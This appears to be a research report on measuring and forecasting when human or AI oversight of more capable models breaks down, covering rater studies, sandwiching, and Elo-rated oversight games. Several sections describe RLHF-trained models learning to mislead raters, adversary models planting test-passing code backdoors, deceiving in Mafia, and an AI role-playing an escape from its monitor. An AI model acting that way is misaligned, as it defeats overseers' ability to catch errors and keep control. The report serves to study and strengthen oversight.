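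Two years later, in the code study, the models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor performance mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer and so lower $t$. Contractors who worked with a model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone, and wrote more complete reviews than contractors without help.

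In the same study, OpenAI took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless. When a second rater checked such answers without help, the rating fell substantially in 6% of cases. When a model had flagged a problem and the second rater saw its criticism, the rating fell substantially in 24% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only answers the model had flagged. But they suggest that an unaided second rater misses many of the errors that the first one missed.

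### Whether training concentrates errors where raters miss them

So far $t$ and $f$ have described the raters' response to a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems trained for human approval will make errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The AI needn't intend to deceive anyone for this to happen, because errors that reviewers notice earn less reward and become rarer, which leaves the ones they overlook.

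The effect can be large even in a simple case. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors, which raters approve 10% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they approve 50% of the time. Then $f=0.3$. If training makes each kind more or less common in proportion to its approval, five-sixths of the remaining errors are subtle, and $f$ rises to 0.43. More generally, let $v_i$ be the share of wrong answers that are of kind $i$, and $f_i$ the rate at which raters approve that kind. In a simple model where training increases the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how far its approval exceeds the average, $f$ rises at the rate

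$$\frac{df}{ds} = \sum_i v_i (f_i - f)^2,$$

where $s$ measures the amount of training. This is the variance of approval across the wrong answers, so $f$ stays constant only if raters find every kind of error equally hard to spot. By the same reasoning, $t$ rises as the model learns to present right answers more convincingly. The argument therefore predicts a rise in $f$, but it doesn't settle whether $t-f$ will shrink.

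The main experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters and now long out of date, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They had 35 raters judge the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters saw answers to 250 questions per task from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

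Raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and their approval of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models had barely become more accurate. The raters had not grown careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and tested them a little more. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote and were also harder to read.

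The results also give a rough estimate of $t-f$. When half of the answers are right, $t-f = 1-2e$, where $e$ is the share that raters misjudge. With the first reward model, $e$ rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. If about half of those answers were right, $t-f$ fell from 0.14 to $-0.17$, and below zero approval favours wrong answers. With the second reward model, on the same assumption, $t-f$ fell from 0.18 to 0.04.

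Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training behind these figures was not normal, so the figures are not strong support for the Institute's argument. The code gave the reward models no passage, so they could not check whether an answer was true. It also cut the passages so short for the model in training that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. A model trained this way can earn reward by sounding right but hardly ever by being right. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

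They reran only the version with the general reward model, and without human raters, so $t$ and $f$ after the repair are unknown. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so missing information doesn't always produce the original result. The program-writing experiment had a milder form of the same problem, as the code cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions. The results are still evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the right ones, but the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is still unknown.

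OpenAI's work with planted bugs gives some support to the Institute's argument. When contractors chose bugs that a reviewing model tended to miss, the bugs also became harder for the human researchers to find. This suggests that selecting for errors that one reviewer misses can produce errors that others miss too, though it is not evidence about RLHF itself, because people did the selecting.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not make and therefore do not think to look for. In their example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. None of these rater studies compares such errors with human ones. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, tests that use errors planted by people will overstate how well raters catch AI errors, because people tend to plant the errors that people make.

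Fewer errors can get through even when $f$ rises, if the model also becomes more accurate. Out of 100 answers, raters approve $100(1-p)f$ wrong ones. In the repaired experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. If $f$ nevertheless rose from 0.47 to 0.70, as in the original, the number of wrong answers approved per 100 would fall from about 24 to about 20. This is an improvement for a chatbot, but it is less reassuring for research on whether a new model is safe to release, where a single missed error could matter more than many correct results.

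A fairer test of the argument would give the model and the reward model everything they need to identify the right answer, then have human raters judge the same questions before and after training to measure $t$ and $f$. For research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. Until someone runs such a test, developers should measure $f$ after RLHF and again after each further round, because an $f$ based on an untrained model's errors is likely to be too low.

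## Sandwiching: testing non-experts against models and experts

Checking raters against specialists works only while the specialists know more than the model. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design for use during this period. Non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at some task, and experts, who are better than the model, grade the result. The non-experts have a capable assistant that may mislead them and nobody to ask, as everyone will if models outperform the best specialists. In the experiment, however, experts can find the non-experts' mistakes before they cause harm.

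The developer in the medical example would start by giving the same questions to lay raters, the model and specialists, to confirm that the model's score lies between the other two. The raters then work with the model, using the oversight technique being tested. They may cross-examine the model, compare its replies or retrain it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) bars the raters from using any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written, which rules out medical textbooks. The specialists grade the answers only after the raters decide they are good enough.

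If the specialists grade the results poorly, the developer changes the technique and repeats the exercise. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, because with a superhuman model nobody could grade the results and ask for another attempt. Each repetition also lets some of the specialists' knowledge leak into the technique, because the developer keeps whatever the specialists graded well. To make a forecast, the developer should therefore take the final measurement with new raters and new questions, on several models.

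### The first experiment, and a second look at it

Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried a simplified version of sandwiching in 2022 with a chat model that is now long out of date. Participants could talk to the model however they liked while answering 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, or 100 from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories. They had five minutes to read a QuALITY story that takes 15 to 30, so on that test they counted as non-experts because they lacked time, not knowledge. No experts took part; the right answers came from the datasets, and the expert scores are published estimates.

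| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. Their margin over the model was about 18 points when researchers asked it directly, but only about 10 when it reasoned step by step and a reward model picked the best of 20 attempts. A developer should use the strongest score the model can reach without human help as the baseline. Otherwise, the developer will credit the overseers with gains that come from better prompting.

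The experiment was small, with ten participants. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of them because they beat the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%, and so did not count as non-experts. Excluding them follows from the design, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Even when the combined vote of the remaining four participants on MMLU was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

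Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that participants on MMLU sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and were most accurate when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. In this way, a human and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the human never evaluates the model's arguments.

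The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people also talk longer about hard questions, even when talking helps. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could explain the whole MMLU result. Suppose participants either know an answer or guess among four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they give those answers and accept the model's direct answer to every other question, they score $43 + 57 \times 0.572 \approx 76\%$, almost exactly their actual score. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't, whereas the questions people know are probably also easier for the model.

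The strategy's advantage over deference is easy to write down. If people know a share $k$ of the answers, and the model gets a share $a_k$ of those same questions right, the advantage is

$$k(1-a_k).$$

A person's advantage over the model comes only from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If the person knows 43% of the questions ($k=0.43$), the advantage is 18 points when the model's accuracy on those questions, $a_k$, is 57%. It falls to 4 points when $a_k$ is 90% and to less than 1 point when $a_k$ is 98%. People therefore lose this advantage as models learn more, however carefully people work.

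On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and success. Participants had not read the story, so they were unlikely to know the answers already. Many asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the text. Checking quotations this way may keep working for longer than relying on prior knowledge, but only for tasks where there is something to look up.

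### Two experiments on unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* gives the details.

In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. Their own first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with advice on how to do so based on what had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, so accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Participants ended at 71%, which is significantly lower. Those who had read the arguments got 73%, which is not clearly different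 from 75%, and the others got 69%. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants noticed a contradiction in its replies or pieced the answer together from them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is wrong but consistent, or that deceives competently.

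Participants in Study 2 had more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

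The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant, unable to follow a legal question, wrote that "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The suggested research questions were also mediocre. According to the 2026 version, experts reviewed the questions suggested for answers GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

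Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. So people who had both GPT-4's answer and the internet did no better than people with only the internet, or than GPT-4 alone. If they had combined the two sources well, they should have beaten both. The spread of scores suggests that they mostly deferred to GPT-4. The standard deviation was 12 points among the ten unassisted people and about 5 among the 106 who saw GPT-4's answer, whose scores clustered near GPT-4's own. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study. Ten people are too few to prove much, but these scores raise the possibility that seeing the model's answer made some good researchers worse.

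Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple protocols they tried, not to others such as multi-round debates. They also say they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol beat human judges who simply saw the answer a frontier model had chosen and argued for.

Earlier research on teams of people and AI had similar results. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that teams did worse on average than the better of their two members alone, although not in studies from 2022 and 2023. Teams tended to beat both members when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working as a team also tended to reduce accuracy on decisions and improve content creation. In sandwiching, people make decisions about the work of a model that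 is better than they are, so on this evidence teams would not usually beat the model.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's may not be enough to stop them from deferring to it. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did worse if people saw the AI's answer before attempting the problem. But participants in both of Recchia's studies were asked to guess first, and they still deferred.

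### Which number forecasts the breaking point

Suppose non-experts get 50% of two-option questions right on their own, experts get 90% and the model gets 70%. With the model's help, the non-experts reach 76%, which closes 65% of the 40-point gap between them and the experts. But they would have scored 70% by accepting every answer the model gave, so their oversight added only 6 points. A year later, the model scores 85% and the assisted non-experts score 86%. They have now closed 90% of the gap, even though their oversight adds only 1 point.

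A rise in the share of the expert gap closed doesn't show that oversight is improving, because the share rises whenever the model improves, even if the overseers do nothing. People who accepted every answer would have closed 50% of the gap with the first model and 88% with the second. The margin over deference is the number to forecast from, because the technique breaks when that margin reaches zero, by the criterion $q(c) \le a(c)$.

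The margin also depends on the model's accuracy, so the developer should work out why it is shrinking. On a two-option question, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. With $t$ and $f$ as before, the shares of right and wrong answers that people approve, the margin is

$$q-a = (1-a)(1-f) - a(1-t).$$

The first term counts the wrong answers that overseers put right, and the second the right answers that they spoil. Both results in the example fit $t=0.96$ and $f=0.71$. Out of 100 answers from the first model, the non-experts repair about 9 and spoil 3. From the second, they repair about 4 and spoil 3. They are exactly as good at judging answers as before, but they have half as many errors to find and more right answers to spoil. The margin is zero when

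$$a = \frac{1-f}{(1-f)+(1-t)},$$

which here is 88%. The technique would break just before the model caught up with the experts. If the stronger model's errors were also harder to spot, so that $f$ rose to 0.80, the breaking point would drop to 83%, and the second model would already be past it.

The same formula fits Recchia's first study. Participants corrected 72 of 192 wrong answers, so $1-f$ was about 0.38, and their overall score of 71% implies that $t$ was about 0.82. At those values, they would have broken even with a model that was about 68% accurate. The study's model was 75% accurate, above the break-even point, so participants scored below it. The estimate is rough because people might treat a less accurate model differently.

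Forecasting $t$, $f$ and the model's accuracy separately, and calculating the margin from them, is therefore better than drawing a line through a few margins. It also takes far fewer questions than waiting until the margin is small. With one non-expert per question, the developer needs about 125 questions to show that a true margin of 6 points is above zero, by the usual standard of two standard errors, and about 3,100 for a margin of 1 point.

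### When the model passes the experts

Eventually the model may be as good as the experts, and then nobody can reliably grade it. This won't be obvious from the scores, because the experts will still give verdicts. Suppose experts are right about 95% of two-option questions, the model is right about 98%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on about 7 questions in 100, and the experts are wrong on about 5 of those. If the experts' verdicts are the answer key, most of the answers recorded as the model's errors are actually the experts' errors. Non-experts also lose marks when they rightly side with the model and gain marks when they share the experts' misconceptions.

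The developer can watch for this by giving the disputed questions to other specialists, who get more time and aren't told which answer came from the model. Once these specialists side with the model in about half of the disputes, the model has caught up with the people who wrote the answer key.

Extra time can also restore the missing layer of experts for a while. The QuALITY experiment created its "experts" by letting people read the whole story. Similarly, a specialist with a week and a laboratory may still be able to grade a model that outperforms her when she has only an hour. If even this fails, the developer can only extrapolate from measurements of weaker models.

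### Substitutes for people

An AI system can play the non-expert, which makes it practical to repeat the experiment on many models. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested a method for getting a model to write website requirements that match what the user wants. The user answers a series of small questions, mostly by choosing or ranking options, and later questions are adapted to the answers. DeepSeek-R1 played a user with no technical knowledge, and another model graded the result against a hidden list of what the user wanted. The researchers used 37 test cases and checked the simulated user against real users.

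| Requirements met (%) | No conversation | Free conversation | Small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, which is the gain over free conversation with Gemini. But free conversation did worse than no conversation for two of the three models. The no-conversation condition is the closest to deference here, since the user accepts what the model writes after the first request. Compared with that, the small questions added 19 points for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini and only 2 for Claude. The comparison is inexact because the no-conversation results come from each company's coding agent.

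DeepSeek-R1 was also only simulating ignorance about websites, and people's real gaps in knowledge may lead to different mistakes. A developer could use simulated non-experts to find the rough shape of the curve and then measure a few points on it with people. But this works only if AI judges respond to a model's arguments as people do, and Carro and colleagues' debates give some reason to doubt that they do.

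When a task is too broad for any one expert, several can each check a part. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, every question has $K$ possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in her field. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has, but she can say that it isn't heart disease. If the model's answer is wrong, the chance that it is the very option she has ruled out is $1/(K-1)$. So if the model chose a share $h$ of the ruled-out options, its accuracy is

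$$A = 1-(K-1)h.$$

With four options and $h=5\%$, the model is 85% accurate, and the developer has learned this without anyone knowing all the answers. The developer can apply the same formula to the assisted non-experts and subtract the model's accuracy from theirs to get the margin over deference.

Partial answers carry less information than full ones, so the developer needs more of them to get an equally precise estimate. With $K$ options and accuracy $A$, the developer needs $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many. At 85% accuracy, that is 3.4 times as many with four options and 17.5 times as many with sixteen. In a test on medical abstracts, partial answers gave an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. In a small test on financial reports from sixteen industries, partial answers gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers, with a standard error of about 16 points, which is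 too large to measure a margin of a few points.

The researchers generated the partial answers in these tests from known right answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so the tests don't show how often real specialists wrongly rule out an option. The method also needs a fixed list of options. It can miss a dangerous interaction between two drugs in a treatment plan, because the cardiologist and the oncologist may each approve their own drug. The method doesn't help once the model knows more than each specialist about her own field.

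A sandwiching experiment doesn't require experts if it uses questions whose answers will be known later. Lay raters and a model could predict which of two treatments will do better in a trial that reports next month, and the result would show whether they were right. This would work even if the model knew more than any doctor. But chance affects outcomes, so even perfect judgement might be right only 70% of the time, which leaves less room for overseers to improve on the model. The developer may also release another model before the trial reports.

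The developer can avoid the wait by using results that came out after the model's training cutoff, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for research tasks, provided neither the model nor the raters can look them up. A harder problem is that no later result will settle some questions, such as whether a model's safety analysis left something out.

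## Scaling curves for the gap between overseer and model

A sandwiching experiment measures oversight of one model at a time and takes many hours of human work. If models act as both overseer and overseen, an experimenter can test many capability gaps at once. Engels and colleagues did this in early 2025 with 14 language models, the strongest being a version of GPT-4o. Those models are long out of date, so their slopes are only of historical interest. The method is still useful because it turns oversight results into an explicit breaking point.

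### Two ratings for every model

In each game, an overseer tries to catch or contain an adversary. Every model plays both roles against every model, which gives up to 196 win rates per game. Engels and colleagues summarise these with two Elo ratings per model, $E_O$ for its skill as an overseer and $E_A$ for its skill as an adversary. The overseer's chance of winning is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}.$$

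An overseer with the same rating as its adversary wins half the time. One that leads by 191 points wins 75% of games, and one that leads by 382 wins 90%. The researchers choose the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to all of them changes no prediction.

The formula uses one rating per role, so it can't capture effects specific to a particular pairing of overseer and model. For example, an overseer might be unusually good at catching models from its own family, whose habits it shares, but its rating would average this with its performance against other models.

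The next step is to plot these game ratings against general capability, for which the researchers use Chatbot Arena ratings. They expect a line with a floor and a ceiling:

$$E(c)=\begin{cases}E_1 & c\le c_1\\ E_1+m(c-c_1) & c_1<c<c_2\\ E_2 & c\ge c_2\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is general capability, $E_1$ the floor, $E_2$ the ceiling and $m$ the slope. A slope of 1 means 100 more points of general capability bring 100 more points in the game. The researchers fit separate lines for overseers and adversaries, and they fit a simpler line where no floor or ceiling appears in the data.

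They first checked this shape on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played against each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, then rose, then levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy. (The first player adds 1, then always brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21.)

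### What the slopes showed in four games

In Mafia, one of six players is secretly the Mafia, and the other five, the villagers, act as overseers and try to work out who it is. Each day the players talk and vote to eliminate a suspect, and each night the Mafia eliminates a villager. The ratings for playing villager and for playing Mafia both rose roughly in a straight line with general capability, but the villager line was steeper, so models improved faster at detecting a liar than at lying.

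Detection can be hard even if its line is steeper. For *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) ran 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o and had GPT-4-Turbo guess from the transcripts which players were Mafia. It guessed less accurately than it did on 28 games between people. Kao concludes that the models deceive more effectively than people. But copies of one model may all sound alike, which would hide the liar without any skill at deception. Since only one model played, the study gives no slope to compare with the 2025 result.

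In Debate, the adversary argues both sides of a question and the judge is the overseer. On three of the four question sets, judges improved with general capability and debaters didn't. On the fourth, performance was mostly flat for both. One would expect debaters' performance to stay flat, because a more capable model argues better both for and against the truth.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary changes a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input. The overseer reads the program five times and decides by majority vote whether it contains a backdoor. Overseers started well ahead, and even the strongest adversaries won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. But adversaries' performance rose steeply with capability while overseers' performance hardly changed, so the overseers' lead shrinks as both become more capable.

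That result is less bad for oversight than it looks, because more capable adversaries wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of working backdoors escape detection at every capability level, and that the share of attempts that work rises from 40% to 80%. The adversary's win rate doubles from 12% to 24%, and the overseer's lead drops from 346 points to 200. But even if every attempt worked, the adversary would win only 30% of games, and the lead would stop falling at 147 points. A straight line fitted to the early ratings would predict that the lead keeps falling, which would be wrong unless later models also learned to hide their backdoors better.

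Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company in which one model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays its monitor. In each of five rounds, both models send a list of five actions to a narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides what happens and, at the end, whether the AI escaped. More capable models got higher ratings as monitors, but hardly higher ratings as the escaping AI. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the models tried similar strategies. The narrator could also be a cause, because if it can't tell a brilliant plan from a decent one, more capable adversaries gain nothing from planning better.

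### Deriving the breaking point

Suppose that an overseer leads an equally capable adversary by 600 points in a game, and that the adversary's slope is 1. These numbers don't come from any of the four games. If the adversary becomes 100 points more capable than the overseer, the lead falls to 500 points. The overseer needs a lead of 382 points to win 90% of games, so the largest safe gap is $600-382=218$ points.

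Now suppose the overseer's slope is only 0.8. After both sides have gained 500 points of general capability, the overseer's lead over an equally capable adversary has fallen by $0.2 \times 500 = 100$ points, to 500. The largest safe gap is then 118 points. A developer who kept the overseer 200 points behind the frontier throughout would be safe at the start but well past the breaking point at the end.

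In general, let $L_0$ be the overseer's lead over an equally capable adversary today, $\Delta$ the general capability that the overseer has gained since, $m_O$ and $m_A$ the two slopes, and $\tau$ the win rate required. The largest safe gap is

$$g^* = \frac{L_0+(m_O-m_A)\Delta-L_\tau}{m_A}, \qquad L_\tau = 400\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The required win rate makes a large difference, as the same illustrative game shows:

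| Required win rate | Lead needed | Largest safe gap today | After 500 points of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 409 | 309 |
| 90% | 382 | 218 | 118 |
| 95% | 512 | 88 | −12 |
| 99% | 798 | −198 | −298 |

A negative gap means that the overseer has to be more capable than the model it oversees, which defeats the purpose of scalable oversight. Yet 90% is a low standard if developers repeat the process with every new model. Engels and colleagues point out that if any one failure would mean permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially with each new model. It drops below one half after seven models at 90% per model, and after 69 models at 99%.

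The breaking gap is also sensitive to errors in the slopes. Suppose the game ratings scatter around their lines by about 50 points, another invented figure. With the 14 Arena ratings in this experiment, each slope would have a standard error of about 0.17. An adversary slope measured as 1 could easily be 0.66 or 1.34, which would put the largest safe gap at 330 or 163 points, even if the 600-point lead were exact. The difference between the two slopes would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the experiment could miss the 0.2 difference that lost the overseer 100 points in the example.

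When the adversary's slope is close to zero, the gap becomes almost impossible to estimate, because the formula divides by that slope. With 218 points to spare, a slope of 0.2 gives a safe gap of 1,090 points, and a slope of 0.05 gives one of more than 4,000. Engels and colleagues describe the adversaries' ratings in Wargames as mostly constant in the paper, but write in their online summary that the ratings rise, though more slowly and less cleanly than the monitors'. Both descriptions fit a shallow, noisy line, but they could lead to very different forecasts. For a game like this, it makes more sense to forecast how capable the overseer has to be than how large a gap it can bridge.

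### Nested oversight

A developer can try to bridge a large gap in several small steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one. If this succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on up to the model that the developer wants to use. Every step has to succeed. If the steps are equal and the two slopes have the same value $m$, the chance of bridging a gap $G$ in $n$ steps is

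$$W(n) = \left(1+10^{(mG/n-L_0)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. In the illustrative game with a 600-point lead and slopes of 1, one step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 76% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 91% of the time and both succeed 83% of the time. The overall success rate falls to 82% with three steps and 80% with four, so two steps are best.

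Splitting the gap into smaller steps doesn't help if the adversary is already ahead at equal capability, because each step, however small, is more likely to fail than succeed. If the adversary has a 100-point lead at equal capability, bridging a 400-point gap works 5.3% of the time in one step and only 2.3% in two. Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer instead has a very large lead, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500.

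Nested oversight can raise the success rate without moving the breaking point. For a two-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 95% of the time, which requires a lead of 507 points. If the overseer's lead at equal capability is 600, two steps can bridge a total gap of only 187 points, less than the 218 that one step can bridge. At a gap of 400, two steps succeed more often than one, but both strategies are below 90%. The second step extends the safe gap only if the overseer's lead at equal capability exceeds about 632 points. With a lead of 1,000, one step bridges 618 points and two steps bridge 987.

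The best number of steps also depends on the slopes. If the overseers' slope is steeper than the adversaries', later steps are easier than earlier ones, and that number rises with the gap. Engels and colleagues found this for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, but one step was best at larger gaps because the more capable adversaries had overtaken the overseers.

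For a gap of 400 Arena points and the best number of steps, the researchers estimate these success rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

All four are far below 90%, and they fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is the highest, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many debates it covers. If it comes from a single debate, the judge is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, and Debate is arguably the worst of the four. If it comes from a chain of two debates, each judge was right about 72% of the time, which is much better than guessing.

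The Elo formula lets the overseer's win rate fall to zero, so it doesn't suit debate, where a judge can get 50% accuracy by guessing. A developer forecasting debate could instead model the judge's accuracy as $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{w}{2}$, where $w$ is the win rate from the Elo formula. To reach 90% accuracy, the judge would then need $w=0.8$, or a lead of 241 points on the refitted ratings.

All four success rates are also extrapolations. The Arena ratings of the 14 models run from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. Of the 91 pairings in which a less capable model could oversee a more capable one, only 8 had a gap of more than 200 points. Splitting a 400-point gap into smaller steps would still require extrapolation, because a target 400 points above even the weakest overseer would have a rating of 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested.

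### How far the games resemble real oversight

Engels and colleagues calculate the success rates on the assumption that neither side reaches a ceiling. If the overseers reach theirs first, replacing the overseer with a more capable model no longer helps. Suppose the overseers' rating in the illustrative game stops rising today while the adversaries' rating continues at a slope of 1. Once the adversaries have gained 218 points, the overseer's win rate has dropped to 90%, and it keeps dropping as the adversaries improve, even if the overseer is as capable as its adversary. If the adversaries reach their ceiling first, as they would in the backdoor example, oversight keeps working much longer than the lines predict. A developer can look for a ceiling by checking whether the two or three most capable models fall below the line that fits the others.

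The fitted lines also depend on Arena ratings, which partly measure what voters like, and on the assumption that the game rewards general capability. *SocialGym* (2026), which rates models separately on different kinds of games, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The models ranked in the same order on its six hidden-role games, the family Mafia belongs to, as on all the games together. But in simple games where players choose from a table of payoffs, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last, 166 points behind. A clean line in Mafia therefore doesn't guarantee one in another oversight task. The study gives each model one rating per kind of game, so it can't show whether overseers or adversaries improve faster.

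The nested calculation multiplies the success rates of the steps, which is correct only if the steps fail independently. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much this assumption can matter when a system assembles labels from several predictions. If ten predictions are each wrong on 10% of problems, 90% of the assembled labels are right when the predictions are all wrong on the same problems, and none are right when no two predictions are wrong on the same problem. Similarly, a chain of ten oversight steps that each succeed 90% of the time could succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, while multiplication gives 35%. For two such steps, the range is only 80% to 90% and multiplication gives 81%, so the assumption does little harm in short chains.

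Shared failures are more dangerous when several overseers check the same work. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, they both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% if they have the same blind spots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that a reliability figure that assumes independence looks reassuring, but nothing in the process reveals when the assumption is false. It also limits its reliability certificates to the model versions tested, which would be awkward for nested oversight because every step introduces a new model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols don't handle correlated uncertainty well when they combine subtask results, such as separate estimates of how honestly a new model will answer.

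Unlike real oversight, the games don't penalise false alarms. Backdoor Code counts only programs in which the adversary tried to plant a backdoor, so an overseer that flagged every program would win every game. A monitor in Wargames isn't penalised for stopping useful work. In terms of the earlier measurements, the win rate reflects $f$, the share of bad outputs that the overseer approves, but not $t$, the share of good outputs that it approves. If a more capable overseer stopped flagging programs without backdoors, it would be much more useful, but this improvement would not raise its rating. This might partly explain why the overseers' line in Backdoor Code is nearly flat.

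Finally, the adversaries were following instructions to play a part. A model that can write a plausible escape plan in a story may not be able to carry it out, and a model trained to deceive might do far better than one asked to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train the adversaries, but the developers of many of the models don't allow outsiders to do so. The researchers recommend applying the method to more realistic settings, including RLHF. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) uses their curves as a starting point for a theory of how to allocate oversight among AI agents, but it doesn't replicate the games.

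*Variation in Verification* (2025) used a similar design without role-play, so nobody told the models to deceive anyone. Several models each judged answers from several others. When more capable models wrote the answers, the judges approved nearly all of the right ones but caught substantially fewer of the wrong ones. The pattern also held with a larger model and with different prompts. More capable models made fewer superficial errors, which probably explains part of the result. Their errors may also have been on harder questions.

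The developer in the medical example could use this design to forecast when an AI overseer will fail. Ten models of known ECI would answer the same medical questions and judge each other's answers, and specialists would supply the answer key. The developer would then fit $t$ and $f$ as functions of the capability gap. Suppose $t$ stays at 0.95 and $f$ is 0.20 when overseer and model are equally capable. The overseer then reaches the threshold from the medical forecast, $t-f=0.5$, when $f$ rises to 0.45. If the odds of approving a wrong answer double with every 5 ECI points of gap, this happens at a gap of about 8.5 points. These numbers are also invented, but the developer could measure all of them on existing models. An overseer that rejected everything would fail the test.

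## Checking gap curves with debates before human and AI judges

Engels and colleagues' Debate game used only AI judges, but developers may want to know when human judges will fail. Other researchers have run debates with both human and AI judges, which makes it possible to check whether a curve measured with AI judges also holds for people.

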